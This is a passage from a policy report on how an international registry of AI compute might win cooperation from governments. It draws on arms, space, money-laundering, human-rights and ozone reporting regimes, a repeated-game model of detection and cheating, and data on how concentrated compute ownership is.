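Governments also report more when they already hold the data. A country that licenses satellite launches knows the date and orbit of each one. Governments without such records report less, and since December 2022 the space office has run a British-funded project to help governments meet their duty to register. Reporting under the Arms Trade Treaty, which requires members to control their arms exports and report on them each year, gives a rough measure of this effect. The treaty's secretariat attributes part of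 the low reporting rate to new members that lack national control systems. It calculates that the rate for 2024 would be 83 per cent if only the 61 states that were due to report for 2015 were counted.

This treaty also shows that a legal duty does not guarantee reports. About ten months after the deadline for 2021 reports, only 62 per cent of members had submitted them. The rate later rose to 72 per cent as late reports arrived. A compute registry that published its figures immediately after each deadline would likewise make its members look less cooperative than they were.

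Reminders probably led more governments to submit biological reports. Since 2006 the support unit, which has four staff and is not allowed to question a report, has distributed the forms, published who has reported and arranged help for governments that struggle. Participation grew slowly and passed half of the members in 2021, though the pandemic may have contributed as much to that as the reminders did. The forms have barely changed. A speaker at a United Nations session in August 2025 said that members last revised them in 2011, and then only slightly.

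States' willingness to report seems to depend more on how secret the information is than on how long the form is. They register most of their satellites, including military ones, because others can see them anyway and a vague description reveals little. They are far more guarded about biodefence laboratories. Some governments with missiles have refused to join even the missile code, whose reports are confidential, because they would not accept the openness it requires.

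Participation fell when governments felt that others were not doing their share, as when Russia stopped its launch notices, or when a report became part of a larger dispute, as with China and Taiwan. Duplication may also have hurt the arms register, because members of the Arms Trade Treaty have to submit a similar report to the treaty's secretariat. The treaty's form now lets them pass the same report to the UN, and members did this with 39 of 72 reports for 2024, compared with 31 of 78 for 2021.

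The missile code has survived more serious disputes. Russia remained a subscriber while it fired ballistic missiles at Ukraine. The European Union's *EU Statement at the 25th Annual Regular Meeting of the Hague Code* (2026) condemned the attacks. In 2023, at least one state, believed to be Russia, prevented the chair from issuing any statement, but in 2026 the subscribers agreed on a press release, according to nonproliferation.eu's *Jordan takes over the Chairmanship of the HCoC* (2026). The routine exchange of information continued in both years, probably because it requires no new decision.

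### Which of these features would a compute registry share?

A list of large clusters would most resemble the space register. Both cover big, expensive objects that outsiders can often find, and whose owners already know the basic facts. A compute registry could therefore receive fairly complete reports on the largest sites. But no public catalogue of clusters is as good as the radar catalogue of satellites, since Epoch AI's list of data centres covers less than half of the world's AI compute. Until that improves, an unregistered cluster will be harder to notice than an unregistered satellite.

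Questions about a cluster's purpose would most resemble the biological reports, since both concern equipment with civilian and military uses. Governments would probably give true but uninformative answers, as they do when describing their spy satellites.

A register of chip sales would resemble the arms register, but there are so few chip sellers that their reports could cover nearly all sales even if most buyers reported nothing. The register could still omit chips that a country makes for itself, as the arms register omits home-built tanks.

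Advance notice of a training run would work less well than notice of a missile launch. A rival's early-warning satellites can detect an unannounced missile within minutes, so failing to send a notice has real consequences. Other states may not learn of an unannounced training run until the developer releases the model, if it ever does.

China's record is somewhat encouraging, because the country appears to object to particular arrangements and not to reporting as such. It stays outside the missile code, but it has joined the space treaty and the Biological Weapons Convention, and it returned to the arms register. The United States has been just as selective. It files detailed annual reports in several of these systems but ended the talks on inspecting laboratories.

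A compute registry's secretariat should publish the share of the world's AI compute that its entries cover, as the space office does with satellites. The number of members would be a poor measure of success. If 150 governments with no large clusters sent nil forms, 78 per cent of UN members would have reported without registering any compute. The secretariat should also have written authority to compare reports and ask about differences, because the arms and biological registers have collected forms for decades without giving any official the job of reading them critically.

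## When have states changed their conduct because of a body that could not compel them?

The arms, missile, space and biological registers provide little evidence that reports change what governments do. The evidence from finance, business regulation, human rights and protection of the ozone layer is better because scholars could compare many countries over many years. Governments have passed laws, rewritten regulations and closed factories after pressure from bodies that could not order them to. In most of the successful cases, though, governments faced harmful consequences from others if they ignored the body, or believed they would.

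### The money-laundering list

The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. It issues 40 non-binding recommendations on how governments should prevent money laundering and the financing of terrorism. *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force* (Zerden, 2022) describes a Paris-based body with 65 staff and 39 members. About every ten years, a team of experts reviews each country's laws and spends about two weeks there. The team needs the government's cooperation, and it assesses laws and offices rather than searching for hidden money. If a country gets too many failing marks and does not improve in time, the FATF puts it on a public list, which it updates three times a year. Most listed countries are on the "grey list", meaning they have promised to fix the problems. The FATF has called for countermeasures only against Iran and North Korea.

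Grey-listing carries no formal penalty. The political scientist Julia Morse argues in *The Bankers' Blacklist* (2021) that it works through banks. Regulators fine banks that fail to check their customers, and Standard Chartered paid $1.1 billion for breaches of money-laundering and sanctions rules. Banks therefore want a simple way to identify risky countries, and in Morse's account they use the list. Payments to and from a listed country become slower and more expensive, and its bankers then press the government to pass the laws it lacks.

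In a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center, Morse said that about 20 countries had strong laws against financing terrorism in 2009 and more than 100 did about six years later. Almost every listed country had such a law within 60 months, compared with about 25 per cent of unlisted countries. None of the listed countries had a strong law in 2009, but they overtook unlisted countries such as Germany and Brazil.

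The FATF lists countries because their laws are weak and tells each government what to fix to get off the list. Some of the difference between listed and unlisted countries must come from how countries are selected. But Germany and Brazil had the same recommendations and took much longer than listed countries to act on them, which is hard to explain if the list had no effect.

The laws' effects are less clear. Morse found that terrorist attacks became fewer and less deadly after countries adopted strong laws, but she acknowledged that those governments may already have been more worried about terrorism. Zerden notes that Morse does not test in her book whether illicit money flows fell.

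### Did the banks really react?

Morse (2019), in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing*, found that international banks moved resources away from listed states. Using data from 2010 to 2015, she estimated that listing reduced foreign banks' lending to a country by about 14 per cent.

Case-Ruchala and Nance (2021), in *FATF Blacklists Don't Work the Way You Think They Do*, question this explanation. The original calculation covered only ten of 47 listed countries because of gaps in the economic data. When they included all 47 in a later version of their work, and added 88 countries that the FATF had never listed, the fall shrank to between 2 and 3 per cent, too small to distinguish from zero. A newer statistical method, with data up to 2020, gave a fall of about 9 per cent, with a margin of error from a 35 per cent fall to a 26 per cent rise.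 They conclude that there is no evidence of a systematic financial effect, but the range includes Morse's 14 per cent, so their result does not rule hers out.

Their interviews give a better reason for doubt. Banks may consult dozens or even hundreds of lists, and they buy detailed information about individual customers from specialist companies. A group of thirteen global banks has written a standard 107-question form for vetting other banks, and none of the questions is about the FATF's list. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman sent banks requests from fictitious customers and found that mentioning the FATF's rules had no significant effect on the replies.

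The newest evidence supports Morse. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* (Lagarda and Verastegui, 2026) studied 86 countries, 45 of which the FATF had grey-listed. It compared money flows in the quarters just before and just after the FATF published its decisions, and estimated changes over a longer period while controlling for many economic factors. After grey-listing, banking and capital inflows fell by 1.3 to 2.6 per cent of quarterly GDP. Inflows recovered only 40 to 70 per cent of the loss after a country left the list.

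This study covers only formal channels, so some of the missing money may have moved to informal transfer services or cryptocurrencies. Its data are quarterly, so an election or a currency crisis in the same quarter could produce a similar fall. The effect was concentrated in developing and emerging economies and in countries more open to trade and foreign capital.

Governments have acted as if the list would hurt them, whatever its actual effect. Case-Ruchala and Nance call this a "rational myth", meaning that a shared belief in the list's financial power leads governments to comply even if that power is mostly imaginary.

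A compute registry could not rely for long on a false belief that being listed has consequences. A finance ministry cannot easily tell whether a list has reduced its country's foreign loans by 5 per cent, but a government would quickly notice whether Nvidia was still delivering its chips. If the first few countries listed for not reporting kept receiving their orders, other governments would stop worrying about the list.

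### Rankings of trafficking and business rules

Since 2001 the US State Department has published an annual report that grades governments on their efforts against human trafficking. *Politics by number* (Kelley and Simmons 2015) found that countries were more likely to make trafficking a crime when the report included them, and also when it placed them on a "watch list". The main difficulty in crediting the report is that the UN adopted a protocol against trafficking in 2000, which gave many governments another reason to pass the same laws in the same years. The study also measures laws rather than the number of victims, which is harder to count.

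The grades come from one powerful state, the United States, which may withhold some kinds of aid from countries in the bottom tier. Since 2008, American law has moved a country into that tier automatically if it stays on the watch list too long, unless officials grant a waiver. A country on the watch list therefore risks losing aid as well as getting bad publicity.

The state that issues the grades can also change them to suit its other interests. *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* (Enos, 2015) describes speculation that the State Department had upgraded Malaysia and Cuba for political reasons. Malaysia was negotiating a trade agreement with the United States at the time, and Congress had just denied fast-track approval to any agreement with a country in the bottom tier. Large countries can also tolerate a bad grade. China entered the bottom tier in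 2017 and was still there in 2024.

The closest equivalent for compute would be for the United States to grade other countries' reporting and make export licences depend on the grades. It could do this without anyone's permission, but the grader would not be a body with limited powers, because the same state would control the licences.

The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, published from 2003 to 2019, ranked countries by how easily a small or medium-sized company could, for example, register or get a building permit. It grew from 133 countries to 190, with ten indicators feeding the overall ranking, according to the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*. The Bank had no mandate over business regulation, but it lent money to many of the governments it ranked.

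*The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) uses press coverage and data on reforms to show that governments changed their rules in response to the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking, and that some reorganised their bureaucracies. In a survey experiment, the ranking affected how professional investors saw investment opportunities. India set up a joint effort across government agencies to improve its position, and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years.

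The ranking's influence did not make it a good measure. In India, the Bank's staff scored only the rules in Delhi and Mumbai, so the country could climb the ranking without any change for a company in Chennai. Doshi and colleagues mention doubts about the index's accuracy and about what governments give up to rank highly. Their evidence does not show how much of the pressure came from investors and how much from politicians who wanted credit for a better rank.

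The World Bank ended its Doing Business report in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data. Investigators from a law firm reported that staff, under pressure from senior officials, had changed China's figures in the 2018 edition, so that the country ranked 78th instead of 85th. When the figures were changed, the Bank was asking its members, including China, for more capital. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the investigators' account of her role.

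A compute secretariat that published estimates of each country's chips while asking the same governments for funding could come under similar pressure. Publishing the calculation behind each estimate would help, because outsiders could repeat it and notice unexplained changes.

### When publicity was the main pressure

Some bodies cannot rely on banks, investors or donors to put pressure on states. Members of the UN Convention against Torture must report every four years to a committee of ten independent experts. The committee questions each country's officials in public and publishes its recommendations, but it cannot punish anyone.

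*Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter?* (Simmons and Creamer, 2019) is the first systematic study of whether self-reporting under a treaty affects human rights. Using data on states' reports to the UN Committee Against Torture, it finds that taking part in the process is associated with less widespread torture. The explanation is domestic politics. Campaign groups send the committee "shadow reports", newspapers cover the hearings, and members of parliament use the recommendations to argue for new laws.

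The main weakness is that governments choose whether to report on time, or at all. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same two scholars, found that reporting depends heavily on what neighbouring countries do and on a government's institutional capacity and commitment to human rights. Governments that report regularly may therefore be those that would have reduced torture anyway. Torture is also secret, so any measure of it depends on what outside organisations can find out.

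Publicity has worked less well against governments that are abusing their citizens on a large scale. In *Sticks and Stones* (2008), Emilie Hafner-Burton studied what happened in 145 countries from 1975 to 2000 after the UN, the news media or campaign groups such as Amnesty International criticised a government. Many governments continued the abuses, or increased some while reducing others. For example, a government might hold an election to answer its critics and then use violence against the opposition. She suggests that some governments did this deliberately, while others could not control their police and soldiers.

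These results might make publicity look less effective than it is, because critics concentrate on governments whose conduct is bad and getting worse. Statistical controls can reduce this problem but not remove it. The two studies also measure different things. The torture committee asks the same government specific questions every few years, and its work helps most where campaign groups and newspapers are free to use it. Public condemnation is often less regular and less specific, and a government that has silenced its domestic critics can ignore it.

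The people who could use a published report on compute would be legislators, journalists, employees and residents worried about a data centre's electricity use. They might achieve something in Malaysia or the United States, though not much in China, and even in a democracy they would find it hard to learn about a military cluster. Governments could also shift their activities, as Hafner-Burton found with human rights abuses. A government criticised for one very large cluster might build several just below the threshold. The secretariat would still have limited powers in the strictest sense, because nobody outside the country would be penalising the government.

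### Help and trade limits behind the ozone procedure

The Montreal Protocol requires its members to report how much of each ozone-depleting chemical they produce, import and export every year. If a report is missing or shows a breach, the treaty's Implementation Committee of ten governments asks the country to explain. This usually leads to a plan with dates for returning to compliance. The committee only makes recommendations, and a meeting of all members decides whether to offer help, issue a warning or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty.

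The Montreal Protocol's mild compliance procedure has had strong incentives behind it. Members may not trade the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. A fund pays developing countries to replace the chemicals, and these countries have more time to phase them out. A developing country that fails to submit its basic data can lose these advantages. Nearly all of the 198 members now report each year, a much higher share than for the arms register or the biological weapons reports.

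Russia tested the Montreal Protocol's non-compliance procedure in 1995, when it announced that it would miss the 1996 deadline for ending production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). The other members supported financial help but restricted Russia's exports of the chemicals, and Russia objected to the restrictions. Donor governments later paid to close the Russian factories, which stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, nearly five years late. This is a single case with nothing to compare it with, and demand for the chemicals would have fallen anyway because the Russian economy shrank badly during those years.

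A later episode involved much less outside pressure. In 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of the chemical CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although governments were reporting almost no production. In 2019, another team used measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace a large part of the increase to eastern China. Chinese authorities inspected factories and tightened controls, and emissions had dropped sharply by 2019. The other members imposed no trade measures on China.

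China had already banned CFC-11 production, so the illegal producers were breaking Chinese law as well as the treaty, and the government lost little by closing them. A secretariat that told a government about a private company's undeclared cluster might get a similar response, though not if the cluster were the government's own. The scientists could also detect violations more easily than a registry could, because CFC-11 escapes into the air and stays there for decades, where any country with the right instruments can measure it.

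To copy the ozone system directly, a compute registry would need two additions. Richer members would pay for other countries' reporting offices and perhaps give those countries access to computing power, and members would agree not to sell advanced chips to countries that stayed outside. The trade rule would give countries without chip factories a strong reason to join, but it would provoke a serious conflict if the country outside were China or the United States.

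### Who could attach a cost to a missing compute report?

Private companies could also react to a list of countries or firms that had failed to report. The table covers the main candidates.

| Who | What they could do | Who would feel it | Who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and exporters | Delay or refuse orders | Countries that import their chips | Countries that make their own |
| Cloud companies | Refuse large rentals | Developers without clusters | Companies and armed forces that own clusters |
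| Insurers | Ask for proof of registration before offering cover | Private data centres | Governments that bear their own losses |
| Lenders | Charge more, or refuse a loan | Companies that borrow to build | Governments and companies with enough cash |

Chip exporters have the most influence, but they have less reason to act than banks do. A global bank loses little profit if it leaves a small, risky country, and regulators may fine it if it stays. Nvidia would lose a large sale if it followed an international list and would face no fine if it ignored the list.

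An export-control agency could treat an unexplained gap in the registry as a warning sign. Under the US remote-access rule, sellers must already resolve doubts about a data centre that cannot provide checks on its customers. A similar rule for countries with poor reports would make exporters ask questions, but it would also add to China's distrust of the registry.

Exporters might also overreact. Morse described Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks and now have one, and said Vanuatu and Nauru for a time had no foreign bank willing to serve them. The FATF has urged banks not to abandon entire countries, but it cannot control what banks do. If chip companies decided that small customers with late paperwork were not worth serving, a government with too few officials could lose access to chips it had bought honestly.

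Cloud companies could require a registration number from any customer that rented enough chips for a run above the threshold. This would put more pressure on developers than on governments. It would work best if Amazon, Microsoft and Google all did it, but an agreement among them to refuse unregistered customers might break competition law unless governments approved it.

Insurers are the weakest candidate because an unregistered data centre is no more likely to catch fire than a registered one, so they have little reason to charge it more. This could change if courts began to hold data-centre owners liable for harm caused by models trained on their chips, because insurers might then see a missing registration as a sign of other carelessness.

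Lenders could act more easily. Suppose a company borrows $800 million towards a cluster of 33,000 H100s, which would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices. If it had to pay an extra quarter of a percentage point in interest because it was unregistered, it would pay $2 million more a year, far more than the cost of filling in the forms. Banks could add this condition to their standard loan contracts without new law, but they would want a reason, such as evidence that unregistered clusters were more likely to lose their chip supply.

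### Would the body still have limited powers?

In all of these arrangements, the secretariat could remain an office that collects, compares and publishes information. An exporter or lender that reacted to its list would be making its own decision, as banks do with the FATF's list. The FATF does have some direct power over its members. The Congressional Research Service's *The Financial Action Task Force* notes that the FATF has no enforcement capability but can suspend members, and Morse said that it threatened to suspend Turkey, which then changed its policy. The power to suspend a member is much smaller than the power to order a government to change its laws.

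If a compute treaty required members to stop chip exports to every country on the secretariat's list, adding a country to the list would in effect be a binding decision, even if the treaty called it advice. The ozone treaty avoids this because its Implementation Committee makes recommendations and the members decide. A compute treaty could do the same, but the accused country's allies might then block every penalty.

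A government affected by a list would probably care little about this legal distinction. If Malaysia's chips arrived six months late because of a note in the registry, its trade minister would blame the secretariat even if Nvidia had made the decision. The minister would want to know in advance what would get a country listed, such as missing two annual reports in a row, and to have time to correct mistakes before publication.

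A clear rule would also make the list more useful to companies. Morse thinks banks trust the FATF's list partly because a country becomes eligible for it after a set number of failing marks. Zerden adds that Morse found at least eighteen official US allies on the list, which makes it harder to dismiss as an American weapon. In 2019 the European Commission tried to publish its own money-laundering list, which included Saudi Arabia and four US territories, but EU member governments rejected it within weeks. A compute registry's secretariat would need members willing to see their own allies on its list.

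## How does the number of participants change the outcome?

A small group of governments can usually keep an agreement and penalise violators more easily than a large group can. A simple game shows why, and how much a registry could help.

### A game with many rounds

In the earlier example, two states chose once between restraint and racing, and a state that could gain by racing alone had every reason to do so. Suppose instead that the participants face the same choice every year. Each year that everyone keeps the agreement, each participant gets a benefit b. A participant that breaks it gets b + g that year, where g is its gain from cheating. The others notice the breach with probability q. If they notice, cooperation ends and everyone gets 0 from then on; otherwise, the next year starts as if nothing had happened.

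Governments care less about next year's benefits than about this year's. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures by how much. A government with a δ of 0.9 values a benefit of 1 next year at 0.9 today. It must also reflect the chance that there will be no next round. If a government thinks the agreement has a 30 per cent chance of collapsing each year for unrelated reasons, such as an election abroad, its δ cannot exceed 0.7.

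A participant that always keeps the agreement gets V = b + δb + δ²b + …, which adds up to b/(1 − δ). One that breaks it this year gets b + g now, and has a chance of 1 − q of carrying on as before, which is worth δ(1 − q)V. Keeping the agreement is therefore worthwhile when

V ≥ b + g + δ(1 − q)V.

Since V also equals b + δV, this simplifies to δqV ≥ g. In other words, the future benefits that a cheat can expect to lose must be worth at least as much as its gain. Replacing V with b/(1 − δ) and rearranging gives

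δ ≥ g / (g + qb).

Suppose that n participants can each contribute 1 to a joint project. In an AI agreement, the contribution might be the secrecy that a government gives up by reporting its clusters. The project turns every unit into 1.5, and the participants share the result equally. If everyone contributes, each gets 1.5 for its 1, so b = 0.5. A participant that contributes nothing saves 1 but loses 1.5/n, its share of what its own contribution would have produced, so its gain from cheating is g = 1 − 1.5/n.

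The table shows the lowest δ at which participants keep the agreement. The last column uses the earlier example's 5 per cent chance that a secretariat notices undeclared work in a known cluster.

| Participants | Gain from cheating (g) | δ needed if others notice every breach | If they notice half | If they notice 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.97 |
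| 10 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 0.98 |

Most of the increase in the required δ comes between two and five participants, and going from ten to a hundred makes little difference. Detection matters about as much as the number of participants. Two participants that notice only a quarter of breaches need a δ of 0.67, slightly higher than the δ a hundred participants need when they notice every breach.

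The table assumes that adding participants does not make the project more productive. A registry might become more productive as it grows, because each new report makes the others easier to check. If ten participants could turn each unit into 2 instead of 1.5, they would need a δ of 0.44 when they notice every breach. This is still higher than the 0.33 that two participants need at 1.5, but much lower than the 0.63 that ten need.

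### What a registry adds to the game

A registry can raise q, because a government is more likely to notice a missing cluster when it has a list to compare with satellite images, and it can also help governments notice sooner. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) treats an international institution as an investment that speeds up the game, for example by publishing a register of countries that break the rules. The paper's example is GATT, which helped in this way without any power to enforce its rules.

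Suppose a government's discount factor is 0.64 for a year, and therefore 0.8 for six months (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64). In a group of ten that notices half of all breaches, participants need a discount factor of at least 0.77 between reports to comply. This government would cheat if reports came once a year and comply if they came every six months, provided a six-monthly report is as likely to reveal a breach as an annual one.

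The registry cannot carry out the punishment itself, because in the game the punishment is the other participants ending their cooperation. If they would notice 80 per cent of breaches but act on only a quarter of those, the q in the formula is 20 per cent, and ten participants would need a δ of 0.89 instead of 0.68. A secretariat could improve its detection without changing anyone's behaviour if its members never acted on what it found.

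Larger groups also have more false alarms. Suppose that each honest annual report has a 5 per cent chance of looking like a breach, perhaps because someone entered the wrong type of chip. A group of two would have at least one false alarm in about 10 per cent of years, a group of ten in 40 per cent and a group of sixty in 95 per cent. If every alarm ended cooperation, a group of sixty would probably not last a year. The power to ask for clarification, which a weak secretariat can have, is therefore more valuable in a large group.

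### Why punishment gets harder

The threat to stop cooperating is believable when there are two participants. If one contributes nothing, the other gets back only 0.75 of its own contribution and does better by stopping too. But if one of ten participants contributes nothing, the other nine still get back 1.35 each, a net gain of 0.35, while stopping to punish the cheat would leave them with 0. The cheat knows they would rather carry on, so the threat is not believable.

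Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, notes that a country cannot reduce its pollution for some countries and not others, so when members of an agreement punish a cheat by polluting more, they also harm one another.

The threat of a temporary halt is more credible. In Stone and colleagues' model, the largest state stops the joint project for a set number of rounds and then lets the cheat back in. The threat is credible only if that state prefers this to carrying on without the cheat. With ten equal participants, a δ of 0.9 and certain detection, a halt of two or three rounds would be long enough to deter cheating and short enough to be worth carrying out. With a hundred participants, the others would lose more from even a one-round halt than they would gain from the cheat's return. Stone and colleagues also cite evidence that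 economic sanctions work less well when the coalition imposing them is large.

Punishing a cheat is much easier if the other participants can exclude it. If nine participants share their 13.5 among themselves, each still gains 0.5, so they lose nothing by excluding the tenth. In practice, exclusion has a cost, such as lost chip sales.

A secretariat could use a limited form of exclusion by showing detailed figures only to members that had filed their own. This would matter most to governments without good intelligence services, while the United States and China would lose little. The secretariat would also publish less, so outsiders would find fewer mistakes.

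It may be better to start with rewards than with punishment. *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* notes that punishment is widely considered very difficult in international agreements. In its model, rewards help most when few participants cooperate, and punishment becomes useful later.

### Do large groups always do worse?

In his classic *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that as a group grows, each member receives a smaller share of what its own contribution produces, so it has less reason to contribute. In the game above, a participant gets back 0.75 of its contribution in a group of two and 0.15 in a group of ten. The exception is a member so large that it would gain from providing the whole shared benefit itself. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, adopts Olson's point that large actors have more reason both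 to provide shared benefits and to organise others to provide them.

This exception only partly helps a compute registry. The United States could easily pay for an office that costs about $10 million a year, but it could not supply China's reports, which it wants most.

Some scholars concluded from this reasoning that international cooperation needs a dominant state. Snidal (1985), in *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, objected that the theory must assume states cannot act together. If they can, a small group of leading states may sustain cooperation on its own. Gowa replied that the critics overstated their case because the theory describes real barriers between states.

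The economist Scott Barrett is more pessimistic about large groups. *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) uses two models of treaties that no outside authority can enforce. One model rules out punishments that the members would later prefer to drop. In both, a treaty can do little when many countries share the resource. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains the incentive in such models. The other members do more when a country joins and less when it leaves. Doing less punishes the country that left, but it also hurts the remaining members.

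In the ten-participant game, such a group may achieve little. If only seven contribute, each of them gains 0.05, while the three that contribute nothing gain 1.05 each. If one of the seven left, the remaining six would each lose 0.1 by continuing, so their threat to stop is believable. But each contributor would lose so little if cooperation ended that it needs a δ of 0.94 to keep contributing, even if the others notice every breach.

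According to the UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *International environmental agreements reconsidered*, cooperation among a few countries can produce large gains, though it may fail, while cooperation among a great many lasts only when the gains are small. The report's example of success is the North Pacific Fur Seal Treaty, which had four members.

The Montreal Protocol has nearly every country as a member and still achieved a great deal. *Earth stewardship* attributes this partly to the treaty's limits on trade with non-members. It also describes the economist William Nordhaus's proposal that members of a climate agreement give each other trade benefits that outsiders would not get. Both arrangements reserve some benefits for members, so the number of members matters less.

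The number of participants also matters less when none of them gains by breaking the rule. Barrett (2016), in *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation*, argues that states struggle to enforce agreements but find it relatively easy to coordinate. Agreeing on common definitions is mostly a coordination problem, so a large membership would hinder it less.

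### How many members should an institution have?

Barbara Koremenos, Charles Lipson and Duncan Snidal compare institutions by their membership, scope, centralisation, voting rules and flexibility. They measure how hard an agreement is to enforce by the lowest discount factor that would sustain it, shown in the table above. They expect states to restrict membership when cheating is tempting, and to rely more on a central body when there are many members.

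A central office for collecting compute data becomes more useful as membership grows. If members exchanged files in pairs, ten members would need 45 exchanges and a hundred would need 4,950. With a central office, a hundred members would send a hundred reports. An agreement to limit training runs, however, would be easier to keep in a small group.

Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every state the same terms wastes incentives, because some states would have complied for less. Separate agreements can suit each state but take far more negotiation. A registry could offer separate terms to only the few governments with the most to reveal.

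Many scholars have argued that a broad agreement must be shallow, because members that care less will insist on weaker rules. Gilligan argues that this is true only if every member must adopt the same policy. In his example, five states pollute a shared resource. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit 1 unit and the fifth would emit 2. If the four made a treaty without the fifth, total pollution would fall from 6 to about 3.5. A treaty among all five, with a separate limit for each state, would reduce it to about 2.2. The fifth would still emit 1.34, but the others would cut more because they would gain from its reduction.

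Gilligan acknowledges that the result relies on an unusual assumption that if any invited state refuses, nobody has a treaty that year and the talks continue. Without this assumption, the fifth state would prefer to stay out while the others cut their pollution. Stone and colleagues add that even when states make contributions of different sizes, the trade-off can return if a general rule requires equal effort from all of them, and most international agreements use general rules.

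A registry could apply Gilligan's argument by setting different reporting duties for different countries. The United States and China might report every large site each quarter, while a country with two small clusters reported its total once a year. Adding that country would not reduce what the United States and China had to disclose. All members would still have to use the same definitions and units so that their reports could be added together.

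### How few hold most of the compute

The number of governments that matter is small. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) reports that the United States hosted about 75 per cent of the AI supercomputer performance in the paper's dataset in March 2025, and China about 15 per cent. Economists often measure concentration by dividing 1 by the sum of the squared shares. By that measure, compute was as concentrated as if about 1.7 countries held equal amounts. But the data are incomplete. They put China's share at about 40 per cent in early 2022, and the researchers were unsure whether this was a real peak or a result of low coverage.

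The shares are based on where the machines are. Foreign companies own some of them, and customers in other countries rent some. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* tracks companies instead. Its ownership figures, like Epoch's sales figures, leave out smuggled chips, so they may understate what Chinese companies have.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google held around 25 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022. All five companies are American, so their reports would reveal little about China.

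Some of the leading users are different companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives December 2025 estimates for five developers in H100-equivalents.

| Developer | Compute in use | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
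| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

Together they used about 6.1 million, or roughly 40 per cent of the 15 million or so that existed at the time. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a register of owners would list it under other companies' names.

The concentration may not last. Epoch AI expects that the top developers could take a much larger share within a few years, but the compute needed to match any given model keeps falling. More companies could therefore become able to train a dangerous model, even if few can train the very largest ones. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, in their model of competing AI teams, that more competitors can make a race more dangerous.

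### Two states, a club or everyone?

A registry could start with the United States and China, with a group of countries that hold compute or supply chips, or with every government that wants to join.

| | Two states | Club | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | About 90 per cent of compute, on the 2025 figures | Most clusters and nearly all chip production, if China joins | Potentially all of it |
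| Speed | Fastest, if the two can agree at all | Moderate | Slowest |
| Legitimacy | Weak outside the two | Stronger, but open to the charge that it is a cartel | Strongest |
| Who is left out | Chip suppliers, Europe and countries that host foreign clusters | Most developing countries | Nobody, though Taiwan would need a special arrangement |

A two-state arrangement fits the game best because each side can respond to a breach by itself and the gain from cheating is smallest. But either side can also end it by leaving. President Trump revoked President Biden's Executive Order 14110, so a Chinese official might doubt that any promise by one American administration would outlast that administration.

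A registry with only the United States and China could miss clusters elsewhere. If each country reported only sites on its own territory, a large cluster that an American company built in Malaysia would appear in neither report. Counting sites by owner as well would close this gap for American and Chinese companies. Other governments would have little influence over the rules and might not see the data.

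A club could use access to chips to reward its members. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. By contrast, each of the dual-use goods that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. A small group of supplying countries could therefore shut out a country that refused to report, while everyone else carried on. This would be the only arrangement in which breaking the rules hurts the violator much more than the other countries.

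The club would face problems with or without China as a member. If China joined, the club would have trouble threatening its chip supply, since China makes some of its own chips. If China stayed out, the club would cover most of the world's compute but not the country whose plans the other members worry about most. It would also look like an extension of American export controls. Stone and colleagues find that larger leading states prefer arrangements that exclude outsiders, and demand more from a smaller group. Their simulations don't extend to this case, because the leading state in them is at most half as large as all the others combined, while the United States has about three times as much compute as the rest of the world.

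Universal membership would add the countries that host clusters for foreign companies and those that may build their own later. It would also give the registry's definitions more authority, since more governments would have helped write them. But it would add only about 10 per cent to the coverage of a two-state arrangement, and negotiations would be slow, particularly if every member had a veto. The UN vote on the scientific panel suggests that a large majority could not make up for missing American figures.

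Governments could combine the three arrangements. Washington and Beijing could exchange details of individual sites, supplying countries could track chips, and all members could use the same definitions and report annual totals. *Coalition-structured governance improves cooperation to provide public goods* gives some theoretical support for this. In its model, participants cooperate more in several overlapping groups than in one group without enforcement. Real governments would also have to pay for several sets of meetings, and a country that belonged to all three groups might play them off against each other.

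Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in a later article that agreements go deeper when a few committed states start them and admit others gradually. Latecomers might resent a compute registry that grew this way, because they would have had no say in its rules. The founders could reduce that resentment by fixing the reporting form at the start but leaving the threshold provisional until countries that host large foreign-owned clusters, such as Malaysia, had joined.

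## How do higher stakes change the outcome?

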